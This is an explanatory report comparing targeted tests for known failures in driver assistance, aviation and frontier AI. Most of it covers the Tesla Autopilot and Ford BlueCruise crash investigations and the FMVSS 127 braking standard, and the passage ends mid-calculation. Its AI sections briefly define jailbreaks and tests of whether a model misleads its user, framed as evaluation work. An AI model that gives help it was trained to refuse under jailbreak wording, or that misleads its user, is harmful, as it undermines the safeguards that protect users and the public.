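# Mandatory targeted testing for known failures: driver assistance, aviation and frontier AI

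## What does it mean to require tests for a known failure?

Between January 2018 and January 2022, Tesla cars using the Autopilot driver-assistance system crashed into stopped emergency vehicles and road-maintenance trucks at least sixteen times on US highways. The crashes injured fifteen people and killed one, according to *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022), a report by the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

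After seeing the same kind of crash sixteen times, a regulator can act on later cars as well as those already on the road. It can require makers to test later cars for that specific failure, for instance by driving them at a stopped vehicle on a track. Or it can rely on general safety tests and expect a car with the fault to do badly in them. Regulators of cars, aircraft and drugs all have to decide when a targeted test is worth requiring. The question has recently become a practical one for artificial intelligence (AI), as governments write their first rules for the most capable models.

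### Failures and tests

A *failure category* is a group of incidents that share a triggering condition or a cause, such as crashes into stationary vehicles at highway speed. Two of these crashes belong in the same category because they share a triggering condition, even if their causes differ. One driver may have been looking at a phone, while the other trusted the car too much.

To require a test for a known failure, someone has to decide which cases count as that failure, and the boundary is not obvious. NHTSA took one crash, in Laguna Beach, California, off its list of emergency-scene collisions because the struck vehicle was parked out of traffic with no lights on. Two years later, in *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), the agency placed the emergency-scene crashes in a much wider group of 211, in which the front of a Tesla had hit a vehicle, person or obstacle in its path.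 A test for the narrow group needs a stopped vehicle with flashing lights, while a test for the wider group also needs pedestrians and trucks turning across the road.

A failure category becomes a *known failure* once the regulator has documented the pattern through incident reports, investigations or its own tests. The regulator may still be unsure of the cause, and often does not know how frequently the failure occurs.

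A *targeted test*, or case-specific test, reproduces the conditions of one failure category. A *general test* measures overall performance or safety without focusing on any one category.

In AI, these terms apply mostly to *frontier models*, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable at the time of their release. Developers and government institutes examine them with *evaluations*, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. To test capability, evaluators might give the model programs with hidden security holes and count how many it finds. To test tendencies, they might put the model in a situation where it could mislead its user and record how often it does. Since a model can answer the same request differently each time, evaluators usually repeat each trial and report a proportion. A familiar failure is the *jailbreak*, a way of wording a request that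 gets the model to provide help its developer trained it to refuse.

The table gives an invented but realistic example from each field.

| Field | Failure category | Targeted test | General test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Car strikes a stationary vehicle at highway speed with driver assistance on | Drive the car at a stationary target on a track, with the system on | Drive a long route on mixed roads and count how often the driver has to step in |
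| Aircraft | Cracks form at the same wing fitting in several aircraft of one design | Inspect that fitting for cracks | Load a whole wing beyond the highest force expected in service |
| Frontier AI | One style of wording gets past the model's refusals | Try many harmful requests in that style | Measure refusals over a broad set of harmful requests |

The difference between targeted and general testing is partly one of degree. A test with a broad set of harmful requests is a general test for jailbreaks, but someone concerned with all of a model's faults would call it rather narrow.

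### How a regulator learns of a failure

For driver assistance in the United States, the main source is compulsory reporting. NHTSA first issued its Standing General Order in 2021. The order applied to 106 named manufacturers and operators in May 2026, when the agency described it in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). It covers *partial automation* (Level 2), in which the system steers and controls speed but the driver must supervise at all times. A company must report a crash within five days of hearing about it if the system was on at any point from 30 seconds before the impact and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag or involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For systems that do all the driving, the order also covers crashes in which a vehicle is towed, and many minor ones.

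An allegation is enough to start the reporting deadline. NHTSA wants reports while the evidence is fresh, so companies have to report crashes they have not yet verified, and many of these reports need sorting later. In the Autopilot investigation, the agency reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially alleged to be in use. It set aside 377 of them because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not fully engaged or was unrelated to the crash, or the evidence was inconclusive.

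NHTSA also learns of crashes from owners' complaints, though these included only 12 of the 467 crashes listed in its closing summary of the same investigation. Tesla supplied 259, and 421 came through the Standing General Order or the press; many crashes appeared in more than one source. The agency also sends questions to manufacturers, as it did to Tesla and twelve other companies in 2021, and investigates individual accidents. After a fatal collision in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, its staff inspected the car and the scene.

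Finally, a regulator can run its own tests. NHTSA's staff tested Autopilot and rival systems and found that Autopilot's steering function switched off when a driver corrected the steering by hand, whereas the rivals paused and then resumed. Crash reports alone might never have revealed this difference. In AI, the nearest equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates frontier models before release under agreements with their developers, as described in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). California, New York and Illinois have also passed laws on AI incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

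Every reporting rule misses some failures, because it has to define an incident. In July 2026, the head of NHTSA told self-driving car companies to deal with a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles (Claims Journal, *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says*, 2026). The cars had been driving into emergency scenes and blocking ambulances, and the agency wanted solutions by the end of the month (Popa, *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*, 2026). The Standing General Order defines a crash as a physical impact, so it does not require anyone to report a driverless car that delays an ambulance without hitting anything.

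### Why a count is not a rate

It is tempting to read the number of reported crashes as a measure of danger. But the number of reports that reach a regulator depends on three quantities:

reported crashes = miles driven with the system on × crashes per mile × share of crashes that someone reports

The number of reported crashes is the product of the miles driven, the crash rate and the share of crashes reported, so the crash rate can't be worked out from that number alone. Suppose maker A's cars cover 500 million miles with the system on and have 100 crashes, 80 of which A reports. Maker B's cars cover 100 million miles and have 40 crashes, but B learns of only 10 and reports those. A then has eight times as many reports as B, even though its crash rate is half as high.

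These numbers are made up, but both distortions occur in actual crash data. NHTSA warns that it has not adjusted its crash data for the number of vehicles or the miles they travel, because manufacturers hold that information. The share of crashes that gets reported also varies by manufacturer. Some companies' cars send them data after a crash, while other companies wait for a customer to contact them. Even Tesla, whose cars do send data, mostly receives it for crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and airbags went off in only 18 percent of the crashes that US police reported in 2021.

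The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, has asked NHTSA to require companies to report mileage in a standard format. In 2026, NHTSA decided to leave the order unchanged. It regards the order as a way to detect defects early rather than as a scorecard, and says it can ask a company for mileage once it opens an investigation.

That position is reasonable but incomplete. NHTSA found Autopilot defective by looking at how the crashes happened and whether an attentive driver could have avoided them, without relying on a comparison of crash rates. Well-described incidents can establish that a failure exists and keeps recurring, but not that one maker's cars are worse than another's or that the failure has become rarer since last year. A regulator needs that comparison over time to know whether a new test has helped.

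### Four separate duties

"Mandatory testing" can refer to several legal duties, and a law may contain any of them without the others.

A *duty to report*, such as the one in the Standing General Order, requires a company to tell the regulator about incidents or defects, but not to change the product.

A *duty to test* requires a company to run a given test and report the result. The company may still sell the product even with a bad result on record.

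A *duty to pass* goes further and forbids sale or use unless the product reaches a set result. The US Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards work this way. One, for example, limits how far a test dummy's chest may compress in a crash of up to 35 miles per hour.

These standards require a car to be able to pass the tests, but they don't require the manufacturer to run them. NHTSA (2020) explained in a notice interpreting the law that the test procedures in a standard describe how the agency will check a car. The manufacturer may instead rely on simulation or engineering analysis, so long as it takes reasonable care and the car complies. The notice dealt with cars that have no steering wheel. The standard on stability control calls for a machine that turns the steering wheel in a precise pattern, which is impossible in such a car. In 2016 the agency had told Google that a manufacturer could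 not certify a car if the agency had no means of verifying compliance. The 2020 notice withdrew that position. The car must still be as stable as the standard requires, but the manufacturer may show this by other means.

A *duty to fix* concerns products already sold. For cars, this means a *recall*, in which the manufacturer notifies owners and fixes a safety defect, usually free of charge and sometimes through a software update. In December 2023, Tesla filed a recall for every model equipped with Autopilot. NHTSA then opened a *recall query*, an investigation into whether the fix was adequate.

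In aviation the corresponding instrument is the *airworthiness directive*, a legally binding order to correct an unsafe condition in an aircraft, engine, propeller or appliance. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues one when it finds such a condition and thinks it is likely to exist or develop in other products of the same design. Here the duty falls on the aircraft's operator, and under the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives* (2002) rules, an operator who ignores a directive commits a new violation with every flight. A directive can also prescribe inspections, so a duty to fix may include a targeted test.

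### Before release and after

A test before release can keep a fault from reaching the public, but it covers only the situations the testers thought to include. Checks on products in use can find faults the testers didn't anticipate, though by then people have already encountered them on the road.

In the United States, even the government's tests of cars against the safety standards usually come after a model has gone on sale. NHTSA buys new cars that the maker has already certified and tests them. For example, Tesla itself certified the Cybercab, which has no pedals or steering wheel, and began commercial service in Austin, Texas, on September 3, 2026. That same day, NHTSA opened an inquiry into the technical data behind the certification, which it describes in *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

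Software updates make the boundary less clear. In October 2021 NHTSA asked Tesla about updates intended to help cars already on the road detect emergency lights in the dark. After such an update, the system in use differs somewhat from any version tested before sale.

### Who decides that a product may go on sale

Under the US system of *self-certification*, the manufacturer declares that a vehicle meets every applicable federal standard, and the government does not approve vehicles in advance. NHTSA's *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026) lists fines of up to $27,168 per violation, with a higher maximum for a related series of violations. To make a new test compulsory, a regulator has to write it into a standard, which by law must be practicable, meet a safety need and use objective terms.

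Aircraft makers need *prior approval*, which means the FAA must issue a type certificate for a new design before the maker can put it into ordinary service. The FAA can therefore ask for more evidence and withhold approval before the aircraft carries passengers.

Most AI models need no prior approval. In *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of June 2, the White House told agencies to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced cyber capabilities. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. This part of the order does not authorize compulsory licensing or preclearance. The European Union goes further for the most powerful models, with binding obligations on safety testing and incident reporting, according to CGTN (2026). However, developers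 can be required to test a model without needing permission to release it.

People disagree about how voluntary the American arrangement is in practice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls it "voluntary" in name only. Outsiders cannot easily tell, because the government had still not published the framework by mid-October 2026 and it was unclear which models it covered (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026). China is a clearer exception, because its government can veto AI products, according to the James Madison Institute, an American think tank that opposes such vetting in the United States.

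## What did investigators find when driver-assistance systems kept hitting stopped vehicles?

NHTSA investigated the Tesla crashes for almost three years. It started with collisions at emergency scenes, but its view of the failure changed, and it ended with a finding about drivers' attention. By then the same kind of crash had occurred in Fords, and in those cases the agency examined more closely whether the car could respond to a stationary vehicle.

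### From eleven crashes to 956

On August 13, 2021, NHTSA opened a *preliminary evaluation*, the first formal stage of a US defect investigation, in which staff collect reports and question the manufacturer. It had identified eleven crashes since January 2018 in which a Tesla hit a vehicle at an emergency scene, and at that point it counted 17 injuries, two more than in its later tally. Most of the crashes happened after dark, at scenes marked with flashing lights, flares, cones or a lit arrow board. The earliest was in Culver City, California, where a Model S ran into the back of a fire truck parked along a freeway. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal body that investigates accidents but cannot write rules, found that the driver had relied too heavily on Autopilot, according to *NHTSA Opens Investigation into Tesla Crashes Involving Autopilot*, a summary by the law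 firm Babst Calland.

Later that August, NHTSA (2021) asked Tesla how its cars detected emergency scenes, including flashing lights, flares, cones, reflective vests and vehicles parked at an angle to shield a crew, and how darkness affected that detection.

In June 2022, NHTSA began an *engineering analysis*, the second stage of its investigation, in which it gathers more data and tests vehicles itself. It had added six crashes to its list and removed the one in Laguna Beach, leaving sixteen. NHTSA learned of two of the added crashes only because it had written to Tesla, and it learned of a 2020 collision with a police vehicle in March 2022.

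All sixteen crashes happened on highways with entrance and exit ramps. In most, the forward collision warning came on immediately before impact. Automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes when it predicts an imminent collision and the driver has not responded enough, intervened in about half. On average, Autopilot disengaged less than one second before impact. No driver can see a hazard and stop in that time, so the handover could only have helped a driver already watching the road.

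In the crashes with video, NHTSA found that the scene would have been visible to the driver for an average of eight seconds before impact, which is enough time to stop from 70 miles per hour. A car at that speed covers about 820 feet in eight seconds, and a driver who takes a second and a half to react and then brakes hard needs a little under 400 feet to stop.

In the eleven crashes with more detailed data, all the drivers had their hands on the wheel, yet none took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact. In nine of the cars, Autopilot gave no alert about the driver's attention until the last minute before impact, and in four of those it gave none at all during that stretch of use. Tesla's system checked for hands on the wheel. These drivers mostly met this requirement, but that did not mean they were looking at the road.

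NHTSA also reviewed 191 Tesla crashes of many kinds and excluded 85 because of other vehicles' actions or insufficient evidence. In about half of the remaining 106, the main factor was that the driver intervened ineffectively or not at all. In about a quarter, the driver was using the system in conditions where the owner's manual warned of limitations, such as rain, ice or ordinary roads with cross traffic. NHTSA held that driver misuse does not rule out a defect, particularly when the design makes the misuse foreseeable.

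### What the closing analysis found

The agency closed the engineering analysis on April 25, 2024, after reviewing 956 crashes. It studied 446 of them in depth, using video and data logs where it could, and relied mainly on Tesla's own accounts for the rest. It retained 467 crashes, which make up the first three groups in the table.

| What NHTSA concluded | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or obstacle in its path | 211 |
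| Car lost grip and left the road | 145 |
| Driver switched off the steering function by accident and the car left its lane | 111 |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 |
| Evidence was inconclusive | 131 |
| Autopilot was unrelated or not fully engaged | 81 |
| Car was using a test version of Tesla's Full Self-Driving | 75 |
| Other | 37 |
| **Total** | **956** |

In the 111 accidental switch-offs, the driver's hand on the wheel turned off the steering function, but cruise control kept the car moving at speed. In the crashes that NHTSA studied in depth, the car usually left its lane within five seconds. In the 145 low-grip crashes, the car typically slid on a wet road and hit a barrier. No test with a stopped vehicle would reveal either problem.

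All 13 fatal crashes among the 467 were frontal collisions, and they killed 14 people. For 109 of the frontal collisions, NHTSA could estimate how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. It was at least five seconds in 59 of them, including 19 where it was ten seconds or more, and less than two seconds in only eight. In 82 percent of the 135 incidents where the agency could check what the driver did, the driver either never braked or braked less than a second before impact.

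These figures are good evidence that inattention played a large part in the crashes, and they show that for most of the drivers the hazard did not appear suddenly. But they don't measure how often Autopilot users fail to look, because they exclude drivers who noticed a stopped truck and braked in time.

In *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the summary that closed the case, NHTSA traced the crashes to a mismatch between Autopilot's weak checks on the driver and the confidence it encouraged by being easy to switch on and doing much of the driving. Tesla's system was an outlier compared with other makers' systems. NHTSA also thought the name "Autopilot" could mislead drivers, since rivals tended to use words such as "assist" that imply the driver is still working.

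### What the recall changed

After several discussions with NHTSA, Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 (recall 23V838). It accepted that the system's controls might not be enough to prevent driver misuse. Its remedy was to make the warnings more effective and reduce *mode confusion*, in which a driver is mistaken about which functions are on.

NHTSA's summary of the remedy doesn't mention detecting stopped vehicles. If a recalled car failed to detect a fire truck before the update, the changes to its warnings didn't make it any more able to do so. Because the defect was defined as weak driver supervision, the remedy relied on a more attentive driver to brake. The recall query concerns whether the new warnings improved supervision.

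### Why a car may not brake for a stopped vehicle

A car that can follow traffic for hours can still drive into a stationary truck, mainly because a highway is full of stationary objects that are not in the car's way.

Radar measures how far away an object is and how fast the gap is closing. To a car traveling at 70 miles per hour, a stopped truck, an overhead sign and a bridge all approach at the same speed. A moving car is easier to identify because its speed separates it from the background. Many automotive radars also measure height poorly, so a sign above the lane can resemble a vehicle in it. Designers therefore combine radar with a camera and have the car brake only when the combined evidence is strong enough.

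Setting that threshold is hard because real obstacles are rare. As an invented example, suppose a car passes 5,000 signs, bridges and parked vehicles for each vehicle stopped in its lane, and the system mistakes one in 500 of them for an obstacle. The car would brake needlessly ten times for each time it braked for a real obstacle. Sudden braking on a highway is dangerous because the car behind may not stop in time.

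Speed makes the decision even harder. A car traveling at 70 mph reaches a stopped vehicle 300 feet ahead in about three seconds, but takes nearly fourteen to catch up with one moving at 55 mph. To brake gently for the stopped vehicle, the system has to identify it from much farther away, where its sensors are least reliable.

Ford dealt with the problem by having its adaptive cruise control, the part of the system that manages speed, ignore stationary objects at high speeds. NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025) gives the cut-off as 62 miles per hour and above, while NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) gives it as above 65. The difference is irrelevant to the two fatal crashes described below, because both cars were going faster than 70, but it would matter to anyone choosing a test speed.

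Ford told the NTSB that it was concerned about false alarms from signs, overpasses and bridge supports, and about how unexpected braking would affect surrounding traffic. It said it believed the rest of the industry weighed this risk the same way. The cut-off does not apply to AEB, which is a separate function. According to the owner's manual, AEB can respond to stationary vehicles at any speed the car can reach. But it requires high confidence from the camera and radar together, and Ford's representatives did not expect current systems to reach that level when approaching a stopped car at high speed in the dark.

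Designing a system not to brake for stopped vehicles at high speed is easier to defend for ordinary cruise control than for a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. BlueCruise, Ford's partial automation system, allowed hands-free driving at up to 80 miles per hour. Above about 65, its cruise control would not slow down for a stopped vehicle even if the sensors had detected one. Ford warned in the manual that the system was no substitute for a careful driver, but did not mention this limit.

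NHTSA published much less about Tesla's sensors than about Ford's. Its closing analysis describes drivers meeting circumstances "outside of Autopilot's object or event detection response capabilities", but does not specify those capabilities. Ford's explanation probably applies in part to other systems that use radar and cameras, but it does not establish why each Tesla failed to stop.

### Two fatal crashes in Fords

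On the night of February 24, 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, with BlueCruise in hands-free mode. At nearly 75 miles per hour, it hit a Honda that had stopped in the center lane, and the Honda's driver died. Eight days later in Philadelphia, another Mach-E in the same mode hit a stationary Hyundai at 72 miles per hour, in a work zone with a limit of 45. The Hyundai's driver had stopped behind a broken-down Toyota to help. He and the Toyota's driver, who was standing outside his car, died. In both crashes, neither the Ford nor its driver braked or swerved.

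In each case, the driver of a car ahead of the Ford had swerved around the stopped vehicle shortly before the crash. An alert human could therefore avoid the obstacle, although the driver who did so in Philadelphia lost control and hit a barrier.

In the five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the car recorded its driver looking mainly at the center screen, where he was following directions to a charging station. He glanced at the road three times, for no more than 0.4 seconds in total. The monitoring system still classed him as attentive and gave no alert in those five seconds, though it had given one eight seconds before the crash.

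Ford's system could miss a distracted driver because of how its timer worked. It issued an alert after the driver had looked away for five seconds, but a glance at the road of just 0.2 seconds reset the count. A driver who repeatedly looked away for 4.9 seconds and glanced back for 0.2 would never get an alert, despite watching the road only about 4 percent of the time.

In Philadelphia, a phone probably distracted the driver. Ford's system did not distinguish between looking at the road and looking at something held up in front of it, so a phone held there would not have set off an alert. Alcohol had also impaired the driver, and cannabis may have made the impairment worse.

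In findings published in March 2026, the NTSB attributed both crashes mainly to drivers who failed to respond and relied too much on the automation. The contributing factors in San Antonio were the system's inability to detect and respond to the stopped car and the Honda's position in the lane. The Honda's driver had a blood alcohol level about four times the Texas standard for presumed impairment. The contributing factors in Philadelphia were the car's speed and Ford's failure to link its speed-limiting function properly to BlueCruise. The NTSB did not list the failure to detect the stopped vehicle among the causes there, although it judged that both situations were probably beyond what the cars' collision-avoidance systems could handle.

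The car in the San Antonio crash had a module that should have stored camera images and the confidence level of each sensor's detections, but it recorded nothing about the crash. Ford suggested that the module had lost power. Investigators know that the car never requested emergency braking, but without those data they cannot tell how close it came to doing so. No federal rule required the car to keep that information, and the NTSB recommended that NHTSA introduce one.

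It also asked NHTSA to require better driver monitoring in all new cars with partial automation. It asked Ford to count short distractions that add up over time and to keep AEB on whenever BlueCruise is in use, since drivers had been able to switch it off. Neither NHTSA nor Ford has to accept these recommendations.

Ford defends BlueCruise as safe and easy to understand, and cites more than half a billion miles of highway use. Calculating a crash rate from that mileage would be risky, because Ford could easily have missed less serious crashes. It learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, from the NTSB.

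### Where the Ford investigation stands

NHTSA questioned Ford, among other companies, during the Tesla investigation. In its reply that November, Ford (2021) noted that nobody was alleging a defect in its own vehicles. NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2024) records that the agency opened a preliminary evaluation of BlueCruise on April 25, 2024, the day it closed the Tesla case, after learning of the two fatal collisions from companies' mandatory crash reports.

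NHTSA upgraded its Ford investigation to an engineering analysis in January 2025. By then it had found 32 crashes and 2,004 reports of other incidents, across Fords with BlueCruise and Fords with a simpler hands-on system. Six of the crashes, including the two fatal ones, were frontal collisions with a stopped or slow vehicle or another stationary object in the lane. Among the other reports, NHTSA noticed a trend of owners saying that the cruise control had not reacted to a stopped or slow vehicle, and that they had to brake hard themselves or the car's emergency system had to step in. Near misses like these involve drivers who were paying attention, so they point to a weakness in the car that investigators might blame on the driver if they had only crash reports.

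In June 2025 NHTSA sent Ford a long list of further questions, and Ford (2025) gave amended answers that September. The investigation was still under way in March 2026, according to Claims Journal's *NTSB Holding Hearing on Two Fatal Ford Hands-Free Crashes* (2026), and it does not appear to have closed or led to a recall of BlueCruise since.

On September 21, 2026, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of a third company, comma.ai, which sells a device that owners can fit to an existing car to add driver assistance. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) reports that cars using the company's openpilot software had crashed five times into stopped or slow vehicles in their own lane. In one crash, in Louisiana in February 2026, a Toyota hit a stopped emergency vehicle on a highway. The investigation has just begun, and NHTSA has said only that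 openpilot "may not have adequately detected or responded to" the vehicles ahead.

### Emergency scenes, stopped vehicles or inattentive drivers

NHTSA has described this failure in three ways. In 2021 it described the Tesla problem as crashes with emergency vehicles. When it closed the case in 2024, it described the problem as "lack of driver engagement". That same day, it opened a Ford case about collisions with stationary vehicles. A regulator that wanted to require a targeted test would have to decide which description to base it on.

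The descriptions can all be true at once. Under partial automation, a car hits a stopped vehicle only if two things go wrong:

chance of a crash = chance that the system fails to respond × chance that the driver then fails to respond

Improving either the car's detection or the driver's readiness reduces crashes, but the two are connected. A system that handles almost everything may leave its driver less ready for the case it cannot handle, which is roughly what NHTSA concluded about Autopilot. Better detection could therefore prevent fewer crashes than a track test of the car alone would suggest.

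If the trouble lies in emergency scenes, the test should include their distinctive features. Testers might park a fire truck at an angle across the lane at night, with its lights flashing and cones around it, and drive the car toward it with driver assistance on, then repeat the run with the truck's lights off. If the car stopped only when the lights were off, it would have a specific problem with flashing lights. If it hit the truck both times, the problem would be more general.

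The crash record cannot show whether emergency scenes are especially hazardous. NHTSA set out to find collisions at such scenes, so every crash on its first list involved one. The agency would also need to know how often Teslas passed emergency scenes safely and how often they hit other stopped vehicles. The later crashes weaken the case for testing only at emergency scenes, since neither of the fatal Ford crashes involved an emergency vehicle.

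The case for a test with *any stationary vehicle at speed* is stronger. Ford has confirmed a design limit that would produce such crashes, and owners describe the same behavior in incidents where nobody was hurt. In the basic test, a car approaches a dummy car in its lane at highway speed. The speed matters because a car designed like Ford's might brake for the dummy at 55 miles per hour but not at 70.

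The other conditions are harder to choose. In *Information Request ID EA25001-01* (2025), NHTSA asked Ford how nine factors affected performance, including closing speed, darkness, the obstacle's angle, and whether its taillights or hazard lights were on. Testing only two settings for each factor would require 512 combinations. A required test could include only a few, and the crashes offer some guidance on which to choose. Both fatal Ford collisions happened at night at more than 70 miles per hour, after another car swerved out of the way. A daylight test on an empty track would leave out most of what made those situations difficult.

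If the main problem is inattentive drivers, the obstacle hardly matters. The test would have a person in the driver's seat look away in set patterns, and measure how soon the car warned them and what it did if they ignored the warning. Long looks at a phone in the lap would be easy to detect. Ford's system missed two less obvious patterns: repeated looks at the center screen with brief glances up, and a gaze fixed on a phone held in front of the road. Tesla's check before the recall would have needed a different trial, in which the driver kept their hands on the wheel but looked elsewhere.

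This description has the most evidence, including hundreds of Tesla crashes and the gaze data from San Antonio. It also covers hazards that a dummy car does not, such as a child stepping off a school bus. A Tesla on Autopilot seriously injured a child this way in North Carolina in 2023. The description's weakness is that people vary, and a tester told to act distracted may not behave like a tired driver on the way home. The idea is still practical. The NTSB examined Ford's system with a test driver and an upright phone, and it notes that IIHS and Europe's car-rating program already have stricter test procedures for driver monitoring than US regulators require.

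## How was the stopped-vehicle hazard turned into a required test?

The Ford Mustang Mach-E did well in stopped-vehicle tests by three leading safety organizations, but all of those tests were run at much lower speeds than its crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia. The US government has since adopted a faster test as part of Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127. Cars will not have to pass it until September 2029, and NHTSA now wants to move that date to 2031.

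### Tests at 25 miles per hour

For about a decade, NHTSA, IIHS and the European rating program Euro NCAP have tested how cars respond to a vehicle ahead. NHTSA does this through its New Car Assessment Program (NCAP), which publishes safety ratings for buyers. All three put a target in the car's lane that stands still, moves slowly or brakes. With a stationary target, NHTSA tested automatic braking at up to 25 mph and the collision warning at up to 45 mph, according to the NTSB. IIHS tested at up to 25 mph and Euro NCAP at up to about 50 mph. All of these speeds were below those of the two Fords, which were traveling at nearly 75 and 72 mph.

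Stopping distance grows with the square of speed. A car braking hard on a dry road needs about 21 feet to stop from 25 mph and about 188 feet from 75 mph. A system that recognizes a stopped car only at short range can therefore pass the low-speed test and still fail on a highway.

IIHS and Euro NCAP have since made their tests harder. In 2024, IIHS replaced its test with one that runs at up to 43 mph and adds a motorcycle and a semitrailer as targets. Euro NCAP now has a "cut-out" test, in which a car ahead swerves away and reveals another vehicle, much as happened in both Ford crashes. But the test car goes no faster than 56 mph, and the revealed vehicle is moving.

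In 2016, twenty carmakers also voluntarily agreed with NHTSA and IIHS to put AEB on at least 95 percent of their vehicles. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that they have now done so for vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds. The standard was low. A system qualified if it cut the car's speed by 10 mph in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both, so a car that approached at 25 mph and hit the target at 15 mph could qualify.

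In *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, the 2024 notice that adopted the standard, NHTSA explained why it went further. About 90 percent of new vehicles built in 2022 had AEB, but the vast majority of deaths happen at speeds above 25 mph, where the promise required nothing. Despite NCAP's ratings, only about 65 percent of new vehicles met its braking tests. When NHTSA relied on ratings to encourage two earlier technologies, stability control and rear-view cameras, about 70 percent of vehicles had each feature.

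### An order from Congress

Congress ordered FMVSS 127 in the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of November 2021, when NHTSA's investigation of the Tesla crashes was three months old and had reached no findings. The standard therefore did not come from that investigation, although NHTSA published it on May 9, 2024, two weeks after the investigation closed. NHTSA's research on automatic braking goes back to the 1990s.

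The requirement had appeared in two earlier bills, the 21st Century Smart Cars Act of 2020 and the Protecting First Responders Act of 2021, according to Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026). The second bill's title suggests that some legislators had roadside crews in mind. But the law Congress eventually passed simply requires a system that warns the driver of a vehicle or object ahead and brakes if the driver does not.

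NHTSA justified the standard with national crash statistics. In 2019, rear-end crashes involving cars and light trucks killed 1,798 people and injured 574,000. The agency estimated that the standard would save at least 362 lives and prevent 24,321 injuries a year, at an annual cost of about $354 million. That is at most $680,000 for each life saved or equivalent reduction in injuries. The Department of Transportation considers $11.6 million worth spending for the same benefit.

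A standard for Autopilot crashes alone would have been much harder to justify this way, because the 467 crashes in NHTSA's closing analysis killed 14 people over several years. The wide scope also means FMVSS 127 applies to nearly every new passenger vehicle up to 10,000 pounds, including those whose only driver assistance is emergency braking.

### What the standard requires

eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations, requires a car to have AEB that brakes when a collision with a vehicle ahead is imminent, at any speed between about 6 and 90 mph. This equipment requirement does not specify how much the car must slow down. A separate performance requirement says that the car must not touch the target in tests on a track.

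| What the vehicle ahead does | Test speed if the driver does not brake | Test speed if the driver also brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 6 to 50 mph | 43 to 62 mph |
| Moves at 12 mph | 25 to 50 mph | 43 to 62 mph |
| Brakes while the test car follows 39 to 131 feet behind | 31 or 50 mph | 31 or 50 mph |

In the stationary test, a dummy car stands in the middle of the lane, with its rear facing the test car. The test car holds a steady speed from five seconds away, or about 365 feet at 50 mph. When the collision warning sounds, the tester releases the accelerator within half a second. The tester doesn't brake in any run, but in some a machine presses the brake pedal one second after the warning, hard enough to slow the car at 0.4 g, or about 9 mph every second. AEB has to provide any extra braking needed to stop in time.

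The standard requires cars to avoid contact at up to 62 mph if the driver also brakes, but only up to 50 mph if the driver does nothing. NTSB and IIHS both describe it as requiring cars to avoid collisions at up to 62 mph, which is correct only when the driver brakes. The difference matters for the known failure because, in the crashes that investigators could check, most drivers braked too late or not at all.

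The NTSB says the performance requirements also apply at night, but under the eCFR text, all tests with a vehicle ahead take place in daylight. AEB must still operate in the dark, but no test measures how well it brakes for a stopped car in those conditions. NHTSA does test for pedestrians in the dark, with high beams and with low beams, because about three-quarters of pedestrian deaths happen then. But by the agency's figures, 43 percent of fatal rear-end crashes involving the front of a car or light truck in 2019 also happened in the dark.

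No test scenario uses an emergency vehicle. The target is a dummy that has to meet an international standard, which the US standards institute NIST lists as covering "passenger vehicle 3D targets". The dummy faces straight ahead, so the tests don't cover a fire truck parked at an angle. They also include no flares, cones or flashing lights. The only mention of police vehicles is an exemption that lets carmakers fit an AEB off switch in cars that law enforcement agencies own.

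For everyone else, the standard largely bans such a switch, with exceptions for special modes such as towing. This would mostly meet the NTSB's request that AEB stay on during BlueCruise. NHTSA can also run the tests with adaptive cruise control on, in any setting. But the cruise control itself does not have to slow down for a stopped vehicle, so Ford could keep its high-speed cut-off as long as AEB met the standard. FMVSS 127 also contains no test of driver monitoring, the weakness that Tesla's recall addressed.

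### Two tests for unnecessary braking

A car that braked for everything would pass every no-contact test, so FMVSS 127 also includes two tests in which the car should keep going. In one, it drives at 50 mph over a steel plate like those road crews lay across trenches, about 8 by 12 feet and an inch thick. In the other, it drives at the same speed between two stationary dummy cars about 15 feet apart. It fails either test if AEB adds 0.25 g or more to any braking by the driver.

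These tests cover only some of the false alarms that worried Ford. Neither test includes an overhead structure, and the standard does not allow testing beneath one. A few runs are also unlikely to reveal rare mistakes. A system that wrongly braked for one in 500 harmless objects would have a 98 percent chance of completing ten such runs without an error.

### How much difference braking would make at 74 mph

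The NTSB worked out what the standard might have changed in San Antonio. It assumed that the brakes take 0.2 seconds to reach full force and then slow the car at 1 g, or about 22 mph every second, which a car like the Mach-E can typically manage on a dry, level road. If the car does not slow at all during the delay, the distance it needs is:

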